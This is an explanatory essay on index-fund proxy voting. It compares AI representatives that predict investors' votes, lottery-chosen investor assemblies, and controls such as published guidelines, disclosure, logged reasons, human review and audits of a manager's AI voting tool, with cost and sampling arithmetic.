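| Investor | Holding | Weight | Probability of support | Weight × probability |
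|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $60,000 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.270 |
| Ben | $25,000 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.225 |
| Chloe | $15,000 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.120 |
| Total | $100,000 | 1.00 | | 0.615 |

If the fund owns 1,000 of the company's shares and votes them proportionally, it casts 615 votes for the proposal and 385 against, a net 230 in favor. If it votes with the majority, it casts all 1,000 in favor.

Fulay and colleagues also allow the fund to round each investor's probability to a yes or a no before adding them up. Ana then counts as a no, estimated support falls to 40 percent, and under majority voting the fund casts all 1,000 votes against. The same three estimates can therefore produce opposite results, depending on a setting that few investors would notice.

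Proportional voting without rounding is safer when the model has little information about investors. Ana's 0.45 could mean that she is torn, or that the model has too little information about her. If it had no information about anyone and gave every investor 0.5, the fund's proportional votes would cancel out, while under majority voting a tiny error could swing the whole block. But proportional voting gives the fund less influence over a board.

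*Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* is a proposal with a research agenda, and Fulay and colleagues did not run a trial. They suggest collecting investors' real votes on existing proposals to see how well models predict them, comparing ways of training the models, and then running pilots with asset managers. ProMarket describes a related commercial service from a company called Iconik, which offers shareholders personalized automated voting.

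Fulay and colleagues warn that models may predict some groups' views less accurately than others' and can caricature a group. They cite evidence that long interviews with each person make predictions more accurate and less biased. They also worry that investors who delegate everything will stop paying attention and eventually lose the ability to judge the issues. But most small investors don't vote now, so they argue that a representative could still increase these investors' influence, especially if it notified them of each vote, gave its reasons and let them correct it.

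The proposal's main weakness is that it requires more effort from investors than pass-through voting does. Only 2.3 percent of Vanguard's investors have picked a policy, which takes a few clicks, so far fewer will sit through a long interview. The fund would have to guess everyone else's views from their age, wealth or other holdings, and the models are least reliable when making such guesses.

Fulay and colleagues also hope that models will eventually predict how investors would vote if they had time to study each proposal. Nobody can check such a prediction against a real vote, because the investor never studied the proposal. A manager could test the model by having a few hundred investors study some proposals properly and comparing their votes with its predictions, but that would be close to holding an investor assembly.

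### Assemblies chosen by lottery

Hart and colleagues propose such an assembly. A large index fund would draw 150 of its investors by lottery each autumn. Investors with larger holdings would get more tickets, but each member would have one vote. The members would meet for two weekends about a month apart. On the first, they would choose at least two topics, and a committee of members would then pick the experts and reading material. On the second, they would write voting guidelines for the next season. Landemore, a political theorist and one of Hart's co-authors, also co-wrote the paper on AI representatives, which treats such representatives and assemblies as possible complements.

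The number of seats is a compromise between cost and accuracy. The chance that a group with a fraction *x* of the tickets gets at least one of *n* seats is 1 − (1 − *x*)ⁿ, which is 95 percent for a 2 percent minority and 150 seats. With a simple majority rule, a view that 49 percent of investors hold would win more than a third of the time by chance. Hart and colleagues therefore require 60 percent support, which cuts that risk to well below 1 percent.

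Hart and colleagues estimate that in-person meetings would cost $1.1 million a year. Vanguard's S&P 500 funds hold $1.2 trillion, so an investor with $100,000 would pay about 9 cents a year. They call this one seven-thousandth of a basis point (a basis point is 0.01 percent), but their own figures give about one-hundredth, which is still trivial.

Assemblies have been tested in practice, though none of the examples below involved votes at companies. In early 2024 a Dutch pension fund brought 55 randomly drawn members to Utrecht for three days, and they approved 49 proposals on responsible investment for its board to consider. Altiorem's *Investor democracy* summarizes research on pension funds that combined deliberation with a binding vote of the members. In that research, informed discussion moved people towards investments with a social purpose, even if returns might be lower. In Norway,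 seven non-profits convened 56 citizens in 2025 to discuss the country's oil fund, and the panel sent 19 recommendations to parliament.

Hart and colleagues admit that self-selection is the main difficulty, because people can decline the invitation. The Wheeler Institute's *Democratising Corporate Governance* describes a debate in which critics feared that people with strong views would dominate while a busy single parent stayed at home. Hart and colleagues would pay members $200 a day plus expenses, poll all the fund's investors beforehand, and match the sample to the survey results. They would also let the assembly set its own agenda after the draw, so that environmentalists, for example, couldn't sign up for a meeting on climate.

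The law may be a bigger obstacle for retirement savings. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that the "benefits" pension fiduciaries must pursue are financial. Hart and colleagues argue that the ruling addressed a narrower question, but the Labor Department's recent guidance also leaves fiduciaries little room to pursue other goals. Hart and colleagues acknowledge that most index fund investors hold their funds through workplace retirement plans.

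Assemblies would also cover only a small part of the ballot. Hart and colleagues want them to decide environmental, social and political questions, where investors trade returns against other values. Most votes concern directors, pay and auditors, and these are the votes that would hold an AI-run company's board to account. An assembly could in principle write a guideline on how much management a board may delegate to AI. But someone would still have to apply it, and a vague guideline, such as Hart and colleagues' example "prevent undue animal suffering", would leave most of the decision to the manager's staff or software.

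### Controls on a manager's own tool

Nearly all savers leave the vote to the manager, so controls on the manager's voting tool would affect far more shares than any of these designs do today. The table lists the main controls and, in the last column, the part of the closed-loop argument that each would weaken.

| Control | Who has proposed or adopted it | Main cost | Premise it weakens |
|---|---|---|---|
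| Published guidelines | JPMorgan, BlackRock and Vanguard publish theirs | Yearly drafting; companies can write filings to fit | The vote carries no human judgement |
| Disclosure of AI use | EU rules require proxy advisors to outline their methods and models | Little money; may help companies target the tool | Staff approve votes unread, if the manager reports how many they open |
| Logged reasons | JPMorgan records overrides; Fulay and colleagues propose reasons for every AI vote | Storage, and access to old model versions | Nobody can question a vote afterwards |
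| Human review of selected items | JPMorgan and BlackRock send hard cases to people | Skilled staff | Staff approve votes unread |
| Outside audits | BlackRock has specialists check a sample of its votes | Auditors' fees | Errors in unread votes go unnoticed |

All five measures apply to the investor. They don't stop AI from running a company or drafting its filings, and a reviewer can catch a false filing only by looking beyond it, for instance by calling the company.

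Published guidelines are the most common control and cost little, but they reveal less about the voting process than they seem to. Vanguard Capital Management's *Proxy Voting Policy for U.S. Portfolio Companies* commits its funds to voting on all proposals "case by case". Vanguard as a whole voted on 190,710 proposals at 13,432 companies, according to the Society for Corporate Governance's *Vanguard releases investment stewardship report* (2026). Spending five minutes on each proposal would take about 15,900 hours, or a year's work for eight people. Vanguard could afford that, but the policy doesn't indicate how much time each case gets or whether software does the first reading.

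Vanguard also publishes briefs on a few prominent votes, such as executive pay at Tesla. They show how each Investor Choice policy voted and explain why Vanguard's own funds voted as they did. Extending this to every vote would take little work with a language model. But a model's stated reasons are weak evidence of how it decided, so a log of them should also include what an auditor needs to rerun the model on each vote.

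Disclosure would help most if it covered how often staff open items and change votes, but even those figures could be ambiguous. If staff change one vote in a thousand, the tool may be very accurate, or the reviewers may be approving everything. A manager could find out which by adding some deliberately wrong recommendations to the queue and counting how many its staff catch. It could publish the result without revealing its model or instructions, details that companies might use to tailor their filings.

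Human review of selected items is the most expensive control, but a large manager can afford it. Spending an hour on each of the hardest 5 percent of Vanguard's items would take about 9,500 hours a year, or nearly five full-time staff. Hart and colleagues assume a salary cost of $150,000 per person for BlackRock's team, though they say the true figure may be much higher. At $150,000 each, Vanguard's reviewers would cost roughly $700,000 a year. Small managers can't spread such a cost over trillions of dollars in assets, but they could share reviewers or buy the service from a proxy advisor that still employs analysts.

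An outside audit can cover the routine items that staff leave to the software. If an auditor checks 300 randomly chosen votes and finds no errors, the manager can be about 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 1 percent. At half an hour per vote, this takes 150 hours, however many votes the manager casts. But an error rate of just under 1 percent on 190,710 proposals could mean about 1,900 wrong votes. A random sample could easily miss them if they were all of one unusual kind, such as votes to approve auditors at companies that use AI to prepare their accounts. The auditor should take a separate sample of any such group, and decide each vote from the original filing before looking at the software's answer.
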